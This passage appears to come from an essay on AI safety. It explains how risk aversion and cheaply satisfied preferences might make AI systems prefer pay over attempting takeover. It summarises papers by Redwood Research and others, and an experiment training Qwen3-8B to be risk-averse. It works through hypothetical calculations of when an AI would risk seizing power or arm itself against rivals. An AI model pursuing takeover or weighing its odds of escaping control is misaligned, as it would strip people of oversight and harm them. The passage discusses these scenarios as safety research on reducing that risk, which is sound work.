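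Risk aversion could greatly increase security spending, though. Suppose an AI has $10,000, a rival attacks with $100 of guns, and the AI loses everything if defeated. With m at 1, an AI that valued every dollar equally would maximize its expected wealth by spending about $905 on guns, or 9 percent. The risk-averse AI in the example would spend about $9,100, or 91 percent. It would keep only $900 because more money would add almost nothing to its satisfaction, which is also why a small payment would be enough to satisfy it.

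That conclusion depends on the agent having to defend its wealth itself and for a long time. If developers or a state protected it, it would have less reason to buy guns. It could also spend its money on its goal right away, leaving little to defend. *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly argues that a risk-averse AI cares almost as much about doing some good before or during a catastrophe as about preventing it, so it may prefer a likely salary to a risky attempt to take control. The paper also concludes that slightly higher pay would outweigh any motive such an AI had to seize power to make the distant future more predictable. An agent whose goal is to keep something safe forever would be harder to reassure, because it can't achieve that goal early.

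Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score on a task, as long as developers don't catch them misbehaving. An AI that gets 99 percent of what it wants, and is 95 percent sure that this will continue, would risk a takeover only if it put its chance of success above about 94 percent. Very powerful AIs might be that confident. Satisfying these wants can also backfire if an AI has more ambitious ones, because it can then concentrate on those.

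It is still uncertain whether companies can reliably train such preferences. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes several methods of training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk when the stakes are low, and tests whether the model still avoids risk when the stakes are astronomically high. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that in initial experiments of this sort, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.
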